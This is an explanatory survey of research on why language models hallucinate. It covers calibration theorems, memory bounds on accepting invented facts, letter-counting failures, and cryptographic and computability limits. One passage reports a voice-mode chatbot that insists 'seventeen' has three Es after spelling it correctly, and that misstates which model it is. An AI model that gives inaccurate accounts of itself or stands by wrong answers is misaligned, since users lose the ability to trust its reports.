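The general theorem of 2025 covers such cases even though the singleton bound does not. Suppose that every title appears many times in training, but a calibrated base model has forgotten the titles needed for 30% of its prompts. On those prompts, it can do no better than chance at telling the right title from a wrong one, just as if it had never read the titles, so err_iiv is about 0.15. If abstentions are rare in the training text, the theorem implies an error rate of at least about 30%.

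Kalai and Vempala point out that limited capacity would justify giving a model access to a database, even one built entirely from its own training text. Rao and Callison-Burch tried a similar approach, in which models revised each reference using a record from a bibliographic database. The share of error-free references rose from 50.9% to 78.3%. Their database also covered papers that did not appear in the models' training text, so it supplied missing information as well as extra memory.

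### Guo and Li's memory bound

Limited memory explains why a model forgets titles, but not why it accepts invented ones, since it could in principle reject every title it does not remember. Guo and Li show that doing this is harder than it seems.

In this setting, n of u plausible claims are true. The true claims are chosen at random, so no pattern connects them. The training data include every true claim, and all other claims count as false, so a model with enough memory could avoid all errors.

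After training, the model judges claims one at a time. Its recall, a, is the share of facts it accepts, and its false acceptance rate, b, is the share of false claims it accepts. Its memory is the amount of information, in bits, that it retains about which claims are true. This is at most the size of the file that stores the model, and usually much less. When there are many facts, but false claims vastly outnumber them, Guo and Li prove that

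memory per fact ≥ a · log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) · log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b))

and that no higher bound is possible. The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are. Here it compares the model's decisions about facts with its decisions about falsehoods.

With perfect recall, a is 1 and the formula reduces to log₂(1/b), so a model with 10 bits per fact must accept at least one in 1,024 false claims.

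This case follows from counting. Before training, the n facts could be any n of the u claims. Someone who knew which claims the model accepts could rule out the rest, leaving about a fraction b of the u claims. The number of possible sets of facts therefore falls to about b^n of its original size. Narrowing the possibilities that much takes n · log₂(1/b) bits of information, which the model must have stored.

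Guo and Li also describe a scheme that comes arbitrarily close to the limit. With 10 bits per fact, an adjustable formula assigns every claim a number from 0 to 1,023. The scheme adjusts the formula until every fact gets 0, then accepts any claim that gets 0. A fact would get 0 by chance only one time in 1,024, so ensuring that it does takes 10 bits. The scheme doesn't adjust the formula to exclude false claims, so one in 1,024 of them also gets 0 and is accepted.

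A model with a low false acceptance rate can still accept many fakes. If there are a million real titles among a trillion plausible ones, a model that accepts every real title and one in 1,024 invented ones will accept nearly a billion fakes. To reject every fake, it would have to store the exact list, which takes about 21.4 bits per title. Guo and Li state that eliminating false acceptances requires unlimited memory, but this is true only in the limit where the ratio of false claims to facts grows without bound.

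Forgetting some facts also lets a model accept fewer fakes. With an average of 10 bits per fact, a model that recognizes 90% of the facts could accept as few as 315 fakes per million, and one that recognizes 75% could accept as few as 46. A developer can therefore reduce false acceptances by having the model refuse to confirm more real titles, but only by training for that trade-off.

Raising the cutoff afterwards may not work because of how training shapes a model's confidence. Guo and Li consider a model that gives each claim a probability of being true and incurs the usual penalty for yes-or-no predictions, which is −ln(probability) for a fact and −ln(1 − probability) for a falsehood. They prove that the best use of limited memory is to give all facts the same probability, give some falsehoods that probability too, and give the rest a probability of zero. With 10 bits per fact, one in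 1,024 falsehoods again gets the same probability as the facts. Any cutoff low enough to accept the facts also accepts these falsehoods.

The shared score can be high or low, depending on how claims are weighted in training. If facts and falsehoods each carry half the total weight, the score is 99.9%. If every claim carries the same weight and there are a million falsehoods for each fact, it is about 0.1%, because only about one in a thousand of the claims with that score is true. The fakes are equally hard to separate from the facts in both cases, but a score of 0.1% shows little confidence.

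The theorem concerns judging claims, but a model that answers questions has to produce them. How often accepted fakes become false statements depends on the model's candidate claims and how it selects among them. A model that had stored half of the titles exactly and output only those would produce no false statements, although it would be useless for the other half. For calibrated models, Kalai and colleagues' theorem links accepted fakes to false statements.

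### Tests with random strings and book numbers

Guo and Li tested the theory on small transformers with 8,767, 15,145 and 33,085 parameters. The facts were 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. Each training step used all of these strings and an equal number of new random ones, and the model learned to tell them apart. After 30,000 rounds, some of the false strings scored as high as the real ones, as the theory predicts. The learned scores used about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for the errors the models made.

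The models in the experiment stored close to 2 bits per parameter, which agrees with an earlier estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li for random data. The model with 15,145 parameters had one parameter per string, so it could store about 2 bits per string. The theorem implies that a model with that much memory and perfect recall must accept at least a quarter of the fakes.

When Guo and Li gave the real strings more weight in training, the models recognized more of them but also accepted many more fakes, and they stored less information per string. A model's memory for facts therefore depends on its training objective as well as its parameter count.

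A second set of experiments used Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained language model. Guo and Li froze it and trained a small add-on of about 100,000 or 200,000 parameters to recognize 10,000 facts. The facts were random 13-digit numbers in some runs and real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books, in others. The fake ISBNs had realistic opening digits and a valid check digit. The results were within 14–22% of the theoretical minimum for both kinds of number. Pretraining made learning faster but did not noticeably improve the trade-off.

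The add-ons stored much less per parameter than the models trained from scratch, about 0.27 bits for the smaller and 0.17 for the larger. In one ISBN run, storage came to 3.44 bits per book, which at perfect recall would mean accepting at least 9% of the fakes.

These experiments confirm that training can bring a network close to the predicted trade-off, but the task was artificial. The models were trained on fakes labeled as fake, whereas pretraining consists of predicting text in which false statements are seldom labeled.

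### How much room a language model has for references

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could store 16 billion bits. Suppose that a full reference takes 200 bits, after allowing for the predictable parts of titles and names. A hundred million references would then take 20 billion bits, which is more than the model's entire capacity. They would take up only 1% of the capacity of a model with a trillion parameters.

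The larger model might still not retain them. The figure of two bits per parameter comes from small networks trained only to memorize random data, over thousands of repetitions. Guo and Li give two reasons to expect a language model to have much less room for arbitrary facts. Common training methods discourage memorization, because it often harms performance on new text. Rules and other widely useful patterns also tend to take up capacity first, because they improve predictions more.

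Remembering a 200-bit reference that occurs ten times saves a model at most 2,000 bits of prediction error over the training text. Learning a spelling pattern that saves only a hundredth of a bit on each of a billion words saves 10 million bits. If the model lacks the memory for both, training should favor the spelling pattern, even though a user who needs the reference would prefer the reference.

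### Whether learning rules leaves less room for facts

Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) study this competition in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*. Their setting contains arbitrary "atomic" facts and rules that combine them into "composite" facts. If Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, a rule about family relations implies that Carol is Alice's grandmother. The first two facts are arbitrary, and the third is systematic for anyone who knows them and the rule.

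They divide the information that a model retains about its training data into three parts:

- Rule learning is information about the rules themselves.
- Atomic-fact memory is information about the arbitrary facts that the rules do not supply.
- Excess memorization is information about which of the true facts happened to be in the training data.

A model has excess memorization if, for example, it reveals that its training data mentioned Alice's grandmother but not Ben's, when it could have inferred both. Knowing which grandmother was mentioned adds nothing to the model's knowledge of the world.

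The three parts add up exactly to the total by definition, given that the rules, the arbitrary facts and the selection of training data are independent of one another. The parts compete only when the total is limited, because a model with room to spare could learn more rules without losing facts.

Xu and colleagues put a limit C on the total and extend the memory bound. If the model recognizes all n arbitrary facts, and false claims vastly outnumber them, then

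C_rule + C_gen + n · log₂(1/b) ≤ C

with every quantity in bits. C_rule is the least information that identifies the correct set of rules. If there are 1,024 equally likely sets and the model always identifies the right one, C_rule is 10 bits, and it is lower if the model sometimes gets the rules wrong. C_gen is the least excess memorization consistent with the gap between the model's errors on training facts and on other facts. With 100,000 facts in total, half of them in training, and a gap of 10 percentage points, it is about 361 bits.

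Suppose a model has 10,000 bits for 1,000 arbitrary facts. If it uses all of them for the facts, it has 10 bits per fact and accepts at least one in 1,024 fakes. If the rules take 2,000 bits and excess memorization takes 1,000, only 7 bits per fact remain, and the model accepts at least one in 128 fakes.

Reducing excess memorization therefore frees memory for facts without any loss of knowledge. Rules, by contrast, replace a large amount of storage. In one experiment by Xu and colleagues, 128 arbitrary facts and 4,096 rules imply 4,096 composite facts about one group of entities, and the same rules apply to every other group. A model would need far more space to memorize all the composite facts. Only facts that the rules cannot supply, such as the name of Alice's father or the title of a dissertation, compete for memory.

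### Experiments with rules, data and model size

To test these ideas, Xu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on artificial networks of facts whose entities and relations were abstract symbols. Each training example was three symbols, for an entity, a relation and a second entity, in the same form as "Alice, father, Bob". The models had 0.66 million to 18.4 million parameters. The training data included all of the arbitrary facts.

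To measure errors at perfect recall, the researchers set the cutoff at the lowest probability the model gave to any true fact. They then replaced the second entity in each arbitrary fact with each wrong entity in turn, and counted the false claims whose probability was at or above the cutoff.

The first experiment varied the share of composite facts in the training data from 25% to 95% while keeping the 24,704 arbitrary facts and 4,096 rules fixed. Small and medium-sized models generally had few false acceptances only at intermediate shares. Larger models were less sensitive to the mixture. In a smaller version with 1,024 rules, the larger models also had both few false acceptances and nearly perfect accuracy on unseen composite facts.

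The second experiment used 16, 256 or 6,400 rules and kept the numbers of arbitrary and composite facts in training the same. Models of the same size generally accepted more fakes when there were 6,400 rules. Larger models could again avoid the problem.

Both results fit the budget bound. A rough calculation also suggests that the extra rules could take up significant memory. If each rule has its own relation symbol, matching 6,400 symbols to the right combinations takes about 72,000 bits, or 2.9 bits for every arbitrary fact, while matching 16 symbols takes only 44 bits.

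However, the results could have another explanation. The cutoff depends on every true fact, including the composite ones, so if a model predicts even one composite fact badly, the cutoff falls and more false versions of arbitrary facts pass it. The count can therefore rise even if the model remembers the arbitrary facts as well as before.

This matters most in the second experiment. When training includes equal numbers of arbitrary and composite facts, a set of 16 rules has an average of 1,544 examples per rule, while a set of 6,400 rules has about four. The models may have learned the larger set less well because they had fewer examples of each rule, rather than because they lacked memory. A similar problem could affect the first experiment when the share of composite facts is low.

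Xu and colleagues describe the experiments as qualitative evidence and acknowledge that they did not measure the three kinds of information directly. They also use a mathematical example to show how mixing data can cause errors. In this example, a model represents both kinds of fact with a single bell curve. Adding more composite facts to the training data moves the curve toward them and away from the arbitrary facts, and even the best mixture leads to false acceptances. But the model can adjust only the curve's position, so it could not represent two separate groups of facts however much memory it had.

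A better test of competition for memory would set the cutoff using only the arbitrary facts and give every rule the same number of examples. If false acceptances still rose with the number of rules, mainly in small models, limited memory would be the most likely cause.

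## Pronouns and letter counts: rules the model cannot express or has not learned

Some errors remain even when the training text covers a rule thoroughly and the model has more than enough memory. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with trigram models, which predict each word from the two words before it and were the dominant language models of the 1980s and 1990s. The model has to complete the sentence "She lost it and was completely out of …" and the same sentence starting with "He".

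The valid endings are "her mind" for the first sentence and "his mind" for the second. A trigram model predicts from only the previous two words, which are "out of" in both cases, so it must give "her mind" the same probability after "She" as after "He". If that probability is 70% and "his mind" gets the other 30%, the model is wrong 30% of the time on the first sentence and 70% of the time on the second. If both sentences are equally common, its error rate is 50%, and any other split between the two endings gives the same rate. Giving probability to other endings would only add errors.

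The training data contain all the necessary information. Even if the training text contained both completed sentences a million times each, which would make the singleton rate zero, the model would still be wrong half the time.

### The best classifier in a class

The general theorem depends on err_iiv, which measures how badly one particular model separates valid answers from false ones. To show that every model of a certain design must make errors, Kalai and colleagues consider the lowest error that any of them could achieve.

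A model class is the set of all models that a given architecture can express, such as all trigram models. In the general theorem, a model classifies an answer as valid if its probability under the model is above a fixed threshold. Let G be the set of all such classifiers, for every model in the class and every threshold between 0 and 1. Then opt(G) is the lowest misclassification rate of any classifier in G in validity classification.

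The definition comes from agnostic learning, a branch of learning theory that does not assume the class contains a correct rule. A straight line, for example, cannot separate the points inside a circle from the points around it. Even the best line leaves some points on the wrong side, however many examples the learner has seen.

A trained model, used with the threshold in the general theorem, is one of the classifiers in G. Its err_iiv is therefore at least opt(G), and it follows that

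err ≥ 2 · opt(G) − max|V_c| / min|E_c| − δ

The number of training examples does not appear in this bound. If opt(G) is large, neither more text nor a better training algorithm will bring the error rate of a calibrated model below the bound.

For the two pronoun sentences, opt(G) is ½. The test pairs "She" and "He" with each of the endings "her mind" and "his mind", giving four equally likely cases. A trigram classifier must give "her mind" the same label after either pronoun, so it is wrong in exactly one of those two cases. The same is true of "his mind", so every classifier in G gets two of the four cases wrong.

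But the bound above gives no minimum error rate here. Each prompt has one valid ending and one false one, so the bound subtracts 1/1, which cancels all of 2 · opt(G).

### A bound for multiple choice

Kalai and colleagues prove another bound for questions with few possible answers. It requires that each prompt have exactly one valid answer, so abstention does not count as valid. If every prompt has at least C possible answers, then

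err ≥ 2 · (1 − 1/C) · opt(G)

With two choices, the error rate is at least opt(G). For the pronouns this gives ½, the same figure as the direct calculation.

Kalai and colleagues prove the bound by choosing the threshold at random between 0 and 1. An answer with a probability of 0.7 is above such a threshold 70% of the time, so the classifier accepts each answer exactly as often as the model would give it. The misclassification rate then has two parts:

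- Half of the test cases are correct answers. The classifier rejects them as often as the model fails to give them, so they contribute err/2.
- The other half are false answers, picked at random from at least C − 1 possibilities. Between them, these answers have a total probability of err under the model. The classifier therefore accepts a random one with an average probability of at most err/(C − 1), which contributes at most err/(2(C − 1)).

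The two parts sum to at most (err/2) · C/(C − 1). This sum is the average misclassification rate over all thresholds, so at least one threshold has a rate no higher than the sum, and opt(G) is no higher than the rate at that threshold. Solving for err gives the bound.

The proof does not need δ because it does not compare the model's probabilities with frequencies in the training text. The bound therefore also covers post-trained models, which may be badly calibrated, as long as they have to pick an answer. A classifier that rejects everything is right on about half of the test, so opt(G) is at most ½ and the bound is at most 1 − 1/C, the error rate of random guessing.

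The bound also implies that opt(G) is low if any model in the class has a low error rate. With three choices, if one model errs 10% of the time, opt(G) is at most 7.5%. We can infer much less about opt(G) from a model that errs often, because another model in the same class might do better.

### The cost of a longer window

"She" is eight words before the missing pronoun, so a model that used the last eight words could choose correctly. Kalai and colleagues point out that the amount of data such models need grows exponentially with the number of words they use. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 100 million possible two-word contexts and 10³² possible eight-word contexts. Most of the eight-word contexts are nonsense, but a training text will contain only a tiny fraction of even the sensible ones.

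In its simplest form, a model of this kind keeps separate statistics for each context, so what it learns from "She lost it and was completely out of" does not help it with "She lost everything and was completely out of". It can express the right pronoun for every context, but it has to learn each one from its own examples, much as with birthdays. A longer window thus replaces one source of error with another. An extra clause after "She" would also push the pronoun outside the window again.

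Transformers can read the whole prompt and use the same parameters for every context, so they can learn from other sentences that a pronoun has to agree with its subject.

### Approximation, estimation and optimization

Learning theory traditionally divides a learner's errors into approximation error and estimation error. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (2007), added optimization error, because training a large model to the best possible fit can take too much computing time. The three parts add up to the total:

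- **Approximation error** is the error of the best model in the class.
- **Estimation error** is the additional error from having a limited number of examples. The model that fits them best may not be the best model for new cases.
- **Optimization error** is the additional error from imperfect training, which may not find the model that fits the examples best.

In validity classification, opt(G) is the approximation error and err_iiv is the total error. Suppose that the best classifier in a class is wrong in 5% of cases, the model that best fits the training text is wrong in 12%, and the model that training produces is wrong in 15%. Approximation error then accounts for 5 percentage points, estimation error for 7 and optimization error for 3. If the subtracted terms are negligible, the general theorem guarantees a generation error rate of at least 30%. The bound based on opt(G) guarantees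 only 10%, but it holds for every model in the class.

The trigram model's pronoun mistakes are approximation errors, and so are forgotten titles if no model of that size could store them all. Mistakes about unseen birthdays are estimation errors. The mistakes a small network made before long training taught it to add modulo 113 are optimization errors, if the penalty on large parameters counts as part of what training minimizes. Adding more examples of the same kind reliably reduces only estimation error.

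Kalai and colleagues use the term "poor model" both when the model class cannot represent a rule and when it could but the trained model is a bad fit. Only the first case makes opt(G) large. In the *Nature* version, they introduce poor models as a case of approximation error but later include bad fits. Their main example from modern language models is letter counting, where it is hard to tell which of the two problems causes the errors.

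### How many Ds are in DEEPSEEK?

In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked chatbots how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and told them to give just the number if they knew it. The correct answer is 1, but DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did similarly badly, with some answers as high as 6 and 7. The error was persistent, but a test of one word doesn't measure how often these models miscounted in general.

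A person needs only the question to answer it. Kalai and colleagues note that searching the web may not help with errors on such questions, though it can help with errors about birthdays or titles.

However, a language model does not receive the question as letters. Software splits the text into tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single characters, and replaces each token with a number. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, the usual method builds its list of tokens from pieces of text that occur often, and different models may split the same word differently. For example, Kalai and colleagues show that DEEPSEEK might be split into D/EEP/SEE/K.

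A model cannot tell from the number that stands for "EEP" that the token contains two Es and a P. It has to learn this from its training text, for instance from passages that spell words out. The spelling of a token is therefore rather like an arbitrary fact, but there are only on the order of 100,000 tokens to learn, and many are very common.

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before answering, spelled the word as D-E-E-P-S-E-E-K, went through the letters one by one, and correctly concluded that there was one D. Kalai and colleagues infer that, if the two models had similar training data, V3 is a poor model for this task and R1 is a better one.

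They also consider the explanation that questions about letters are too unlike the training text. Their example of such a question is "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?", which may be rare in training text and mislead some models. They think a poor model is probably the greater factor in letter counting, because reasoning models get the counts right.

R1's success shows that tokens do not make counting impossible. DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model as V3, so both use the same kind of network, which can evidently spell the word and count its letters if it writes down the steps. If the class includes models that write out their reasoning, opt(G) must be low for questions like this one.

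V3's failure is harder to interpret. The prompt told V3 to answer with no commentary, so it had to count without writing out any steps. R1 therefore differs from V3 both in its training and in how much work it can do before answering. Perhaps no network of V3's size could count reliably without written steps, in which case the failure would be approximation error, or perhaps such a network could, but V3's training did not produce one.

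R1's success also does little to rule out unusual questions as the cause, because spelling out the word would help under either explanation. It replaces an unusual question with a series of easy ones, such as whether E is a D. A better test would train the same network on different numbers of letter-counting questions and make it answer immediately. A limit of the model class would be the likely cause if accuracy stayed low even after a great many examples, whereas the rarity of such questions would explain more if accuracy rose quickly.

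The *Nature* version of the paper omits the comparison with R1. It attributes the errors to tokens, which it describes as poorly suited to counting letters.

### How much tokens matter

In *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter (2025) tested this explanation with words and other short strings of four to ten characters. They asked seven models how often a given letter appeared and where it first and last occurred. On average, the models counted correctly 77% of the time. GPT-4o was the most accurate at 89%, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 75%, far better than its answers about DEEPSEEK would suggest.

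These scores may overstate how well the models count. Most letters in a short word occur only once, so a model that always answered "1" could do well without counting. The models did tend to fail more often when the true count was higher.

The way a word is divided into tokens made little difference to counting accuracy, which is some evidence that tokens did not cause the errors. The number of tokens had an average correlation of only −0.05 with success, compared with −0.21 for word length and −0.31 for the true count. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern on a different spelling task, where word length explained most of the decline in success and the number of tokens had only a small effect.

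Tokens mattered more when the models had to locate a letter. The models found the first occurrence 44% of the time and the last 32% of the time. For GPT-4o, the length of the token containing the letter was the best predictor of failure, perhaps because long tokens make it harder for a model to locate each letter.

Tokenization could still cause counting errors despite the weak correlations for counting. All seven models receive words as tokens rather than letters, whether a word is one token or three. Uzan and Pinter's results show that how a word is divided matters little, but they do not show how well a model would count if it read single letters from the start.

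### Correct counts inside a model that answers wrongly

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, looked for the letter count inside the network. They tested open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Each model had to complete sentences such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" with its next token, so it could not write out any steps. The correct answers were split equally among 1, 2 and 3.

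The models scored close to the 33% expected from random guessing. Qwen and Gemma almost always answered "1", while the Llama models spread their answers nearly evenly over the three counts. Larger models were no better, and instruction-tuned models reached only about 40%.

Datta and colleagues then trained probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict information from a network's internal activity. Each probe predicted the count of one letter. At the last token of the word, the probes were right more than 80% of the time in most layers, even for words absent from their training data. They also gave the right count when the model went on to answer incorrectly. Their accuracy was lower at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, but still much higher than the model's own.

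These results suggest that the models' errors come more from poorly fitted weights than from a limit on what the model class can express. The network's internal activity contained most of the information needed for the count, so tokenization had not hidden the letters. A network with the same architecture but different weights in its later layers might use this information in its answer.

The probes don't prove that such a network exists. Each letter had its own probe, but the model has to pick out the right letter from the prompt and use a single output for all letters. A probe can also find information that the network cannot use.

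Datta and colleagues go further and argue that the last layers suppress the correct answer. In Qwen2.5-3B, the final layer raised the probability of the usual answer, "1", by about 30% on average. But this analysis covered only questions that the model got wrong, so the wrong answer had to end up more probable than the correct one. A separate experiment, which replaced parts of the network's activity with activity from another prompt, showed some signs of suppression in the last layer, but they were less clear.

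If the information was there, training may have failed to teach the models to use it because ordinary text seldom states how many times a letter occurs in a word. A model would then gain little in training from getting such counts right. This would support the explanation that the questions are unusual, which Kalai and colleagues considered less important.

### Letter counting in 2026

*From Tokens To Agents*, published in March 2026, states that language models could not count the Rs in "strawberry" until recently. *SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) tested nine advanced models on ten practical tasks that also depend on single characters, such as finding a way through a map drawn in text, and found that they still struggled at the start of that year.

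A product can also fail at letter counting when its developer has better models available. Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, described a video from September in which ChatGPT's voice mode kept answering that "seventeen" contains three Es, even after spelling the word aloud correctly with all four. The chatbot identified itself as GPT-6, but an OpenAI employee replied that voice mode used an older model, GPT-Live-1. That model can pass a question to a stronger one, but had not done so.

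One video cannot show how common such errors are, but it does show that a model can spell out a word and still miscount its letters. R1 also checked each letter as it spelled the word. The voice model listed the letters without keeping a tally, so tokenization alone cannot explain its mistake.

### Facts that a model has but does not apply

Models can also have the necessary information and still answer wrongly in tasks other than letter counting. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking because the distance is short, although the person needs the car there.

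Hu and colleagues wrote two sets of two-choice questions to study such errors and tested models on them without web search. The first set has 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question describes a person in terms that fit both scientists, then adds a fact that rules out one of them. For example, a description of a physicist who did not formulate special relativity fits Enrico Fermi but not Albert Einstein. A model may still choose Einstein because it strongly associates him with relativity. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models.

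The researchers also asked about the decisive facts separately. In many cases, a model answered these questions correctly and still picked the wrong scientist. This is better evidence than a wrong answer alone, because it makes missing information an unlikely cause of the error.

The second set has 500 questions about everyday choices like the one about the car wash. In each, one option is tempting but would not work, and the question itself contains the information that rules it out. Gemini chose wrongly in 3.6% of cases, GPT in 8.8%, Claude in 16.2% and DeepSeek in 36.4%.

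With two choices, the multiple-choice bound implies that opt(G) is no higher than the error rate of any model in the class. On the everyday questions, opt(G) is therefore at most about 3.6% for Gemini's class. DeepSeek's result does not show that its class is any worse, because another model with the same architecture might have avoided most of DeepSeek's errors.

Hu and colleagues explain the errors as a competition between associations. Suppose the association leading to the wrong answer is nine times as common in the training text as the one leading to the right answer, and each predicts its answer equally strongly. In their mathematical model, the wrong answer is about nine times as likely as the right one.

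This result depends on the assumption that the rest of the prompt does not change the balance between the two associations, which is close to assuming that the model will fail. Even the weakest configuration chose the right scientist in more than 60% of cases, so the decisive fact must often have had some effect.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail when the two associations often appeared together in training, because the model may then have learned which one matters. On this account, more text about short walks would not help the model answer the car wash question and might strengthen the wrong association. Examples in which the distance is short but the car is needed could teach the model to recommend driving.

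## Decrypting a message: a rule too costly to compute

Counting the letters in a word takes only a few steps, so a model that miscounts could do better with different weights or by writing out more of its work. Other questions have answers that follow from a fixed rule, and the training text contains enough examples to determine the rule, but no known program can find it in a feasible time. Kalai and colleagues use encrypted messages as an example in their 2025 paper.

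Two people share a secret key, a string of random bits. The sender uses it to turn a message into a ciphertext, and the receiver uses it to turn the ciphertext back into the message. Everything about the method except the key can be public. Anyone with the key can decrypt a message in a tiny fraction of a second, but if the system is secure, nobody else can do noticeably better than guessing.

In the example, every prompt has the form "What is the decryption of h?", where h is a ciphertext. The messages come uniformly at random from a set M, and the same key encrypts all of them. The training text contains many ciphertexts, each paired with the correct message, but never the key. A language model trained on this text then has to decrypt new ciphertexts.

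### Observation 2

In validity classification, half of the test cases pair a ciphertext with its real message and half pair it with a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues say that a classifier β-breaks the encryption if its misclassification rate is at most (1 − β)/2. The value of β ranges from 0, which random guessing achieves, to 1, which requires no mistakes. A classifier that is wrong 45% of the time breaks the encryption with β = 0.1.

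Their result, Observation 2, covers any language model used as a classifier in the way the general theorem prescribes. If the classifier does not β-break the encryption, then

err ≥ 1 − β − 2/(|M| − 1) − δ

where |M| is the number of possible messages. This follows from the general theorem in one step. A classifier that fails to β-break the encryption has an err_iiv above (1 − β)/2, so 2·err_iiv is more than 1 − β. Each prompt has two valid answers, the right message and an abstention, and |M| − 1 false ones, which gives the term 2/(|M| − 1).

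With 128-bit messages, |M| is about 3.4 × 10³⁸ and that term is about 6 × 10⁻³⁹. If the classifier cannot break the encryption with β = 0.01, a perfectly calibrated model decrypts the message incorrectly at least 99% of the time.

The example needs a large set of messages. With only 256, the subtracted term would still be less than one percentage point, but a model could memorize the ciphertext of every message, so the encryption would no longer be secure in the required sense.

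A model that could decrypt messages could be used to break the encryption. Suppose a model decrypted 10% of ciphertexts correctly. One could test whether a message belongs to a ciphertext by having the model decrypt the ciphertext and accepting the message only if it matched the output. This test would accept 10% of the real pairs and almost none of the false ones. If half the pairs were real, it would be wrong about 45% of the time, which breaks the encryption with β of about 0.1. If no fast procedure can achieve even β = 0.01, then no fast model can decrypt more than about 1% of messages, whether or not it is calibrated. Calibration affects only whether the model gives a wrong message or abstains the other 99% of the time.

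### Abstaining on every ciphertext

A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. Its δ is measured over the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/(|M| − 1). The only one is "I don't know", which makes up 100% of the model's output and 0% of the training answers, so δ is 1. The bound is then negative, so it guarantees nothing.

A model that picks a message at random gives each one a probability of 1/|M|, which is just below the threshold. No message has a probability above it, so δ is 0, and the model is wrong almost every time. Someone who has the key and always decrypts correctly also has a δ of 0. A model that abstains half the time and otherwise guesses has a δ of ½ and an error rate of about ½. Each percentage point of abstention raises δ by one point and lowers the error rate by one point.

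Post-training could easily teach a model to abstain here, because the model only has to detect that the question asks for a decryption and that it doesn't have the key. Avoiding invented titles is harder, because the model has to distinguish the titles it has memorized from those it hasn't.

### Enough information, too little time

A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, and each is a candidate rule for turning ciphertexts into messages. A learner with unlimited time could try them all and keep one that fits every training example. The guarantee for finite lists of rules then limits its error rate, with 99% probability, to

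(ln 2¹²⁸ + ln 100) / 10,000 = (88.7 + 4.6) / 10,000

after 10,000 examples, or about 0.93%.

Far fewer examples would normally be enough. If a wrong key produces an effectively random 128-bit message, it fits any one example with probability 1 in 2¹²⁸. About one wrong key would fit the first example by chance, and almost certainly none would fit both of the first two.

The decryption rule is also simple by the other measures that separate sums from birthdays. At two bits per parameter, 64 parameters could store the 128-bit key. Each key gives one rule, so the family has at most 2¹²⁸ rules. Its VC dimension is therefore at most 128, because a family needs at least 2ᵈ rules to shatter d statements.

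But a computer that tested a trillion keys per second would take about 10 billion billion years to try them all. For a good cipher, nobody knows a much faster method. More training examples would not help, since two already contain enough information to identify the key.

Decryption resembles addition with an unknown modulus for a learner with unlimited time, but to a learner with limited time, the decryptions look like random answers. Practically every ciphertext in the training text occurs only once, so the singleton rate is 100%, as it was for both the addition and the table of random answers.

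The singleton rate therefore happens to be close to the error rate of a calibrated model that cannot break the cipher. The singleton theorem does not explain this closeness, because its proof requires independent answers, and here a single key determines them all.

In Kalai and Vempala's definition of an arbitrary fact, "cannot be inferred" might mean that the data do not determine the fact, or that nobody could work it out from the data in a feasible time. A stranger's birthday is arbitrary on both readings. Decryptions are systematic on the first reading and arbitrary on the second, so the boundary between the two kinds of fact depends on the learner.

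The example is consistent with their claim that there is no statistical reason for errors on systematic facts, because the model lacks computing time. The general theorem still covers these errors. Of the usual components of a learner's error, they are closest to optimization error. A network with the key in its weights could in principle decrypt messages by writing out the steps, but no known training method could find those weights.

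Cryptographers usually assume such hardness without proof, and the assumption can fail. For example, in July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that an AI model had cut the expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version of HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. Basu and Sabin's *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (2026) reported that, as of late November, AI had not publicly broken any widely used modern encryption.

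### The argument from computability

A different theorem is sometimes taken as proof that no language model can avoid hallucination. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, asked what a program could learn with unlimited time and any number of examples.

The proof uses diagonalization, a method that goes back to Georg Cantor. Suppose there are three models and three yes-or-no questions. Each model is paired with a different question, and the true answer to that question is the opposite of the model's answer. Every model is then wrong at least once. The same construction works for infinite lists of models and questions.

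In the formal version, a model is any program that always stops and gives an answer. The truth is a function that some program can compute, and it assigns exactly one correct answer to each question. A model hallucinates if, after any finite amount of training, it still gets at least one question wrong. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli prove three main results:

- For any list of models that a program can generate, there is a truth about which every model on the list hallucinates. The list can include each model at every stage of its training, so more training does not help.
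- There is also a truth for which every model on the list is wrong infinitely often. Here the correct answer to each question differs from the answers of all models up to that point in the list, so the tenth model is wrong on the tenth question and every later one.
- For any single model, there is a truth about which that model hallucinates, again infinitely often.

Together, these results show that no program can learn every computable truth from examples. The proof constructs a truth that contradicts the models, so it does not show that any model is wrong about the actual world. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument and acknowledges that it needs a truth defined outside the list of models.

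In another of their theorems, the learner errs because the examples do not determine the answer. It sees how the first 2n strings compare in some unknown ordering and must then compare the next two. Whichever it puts first, an ordering consistent with the examples could put the other first. Similarly, sums of numbers below 57 do not determine whether the rule is addition or quus. With encryption, by contrast, two examples normally determine the key, but the key is hard to find.

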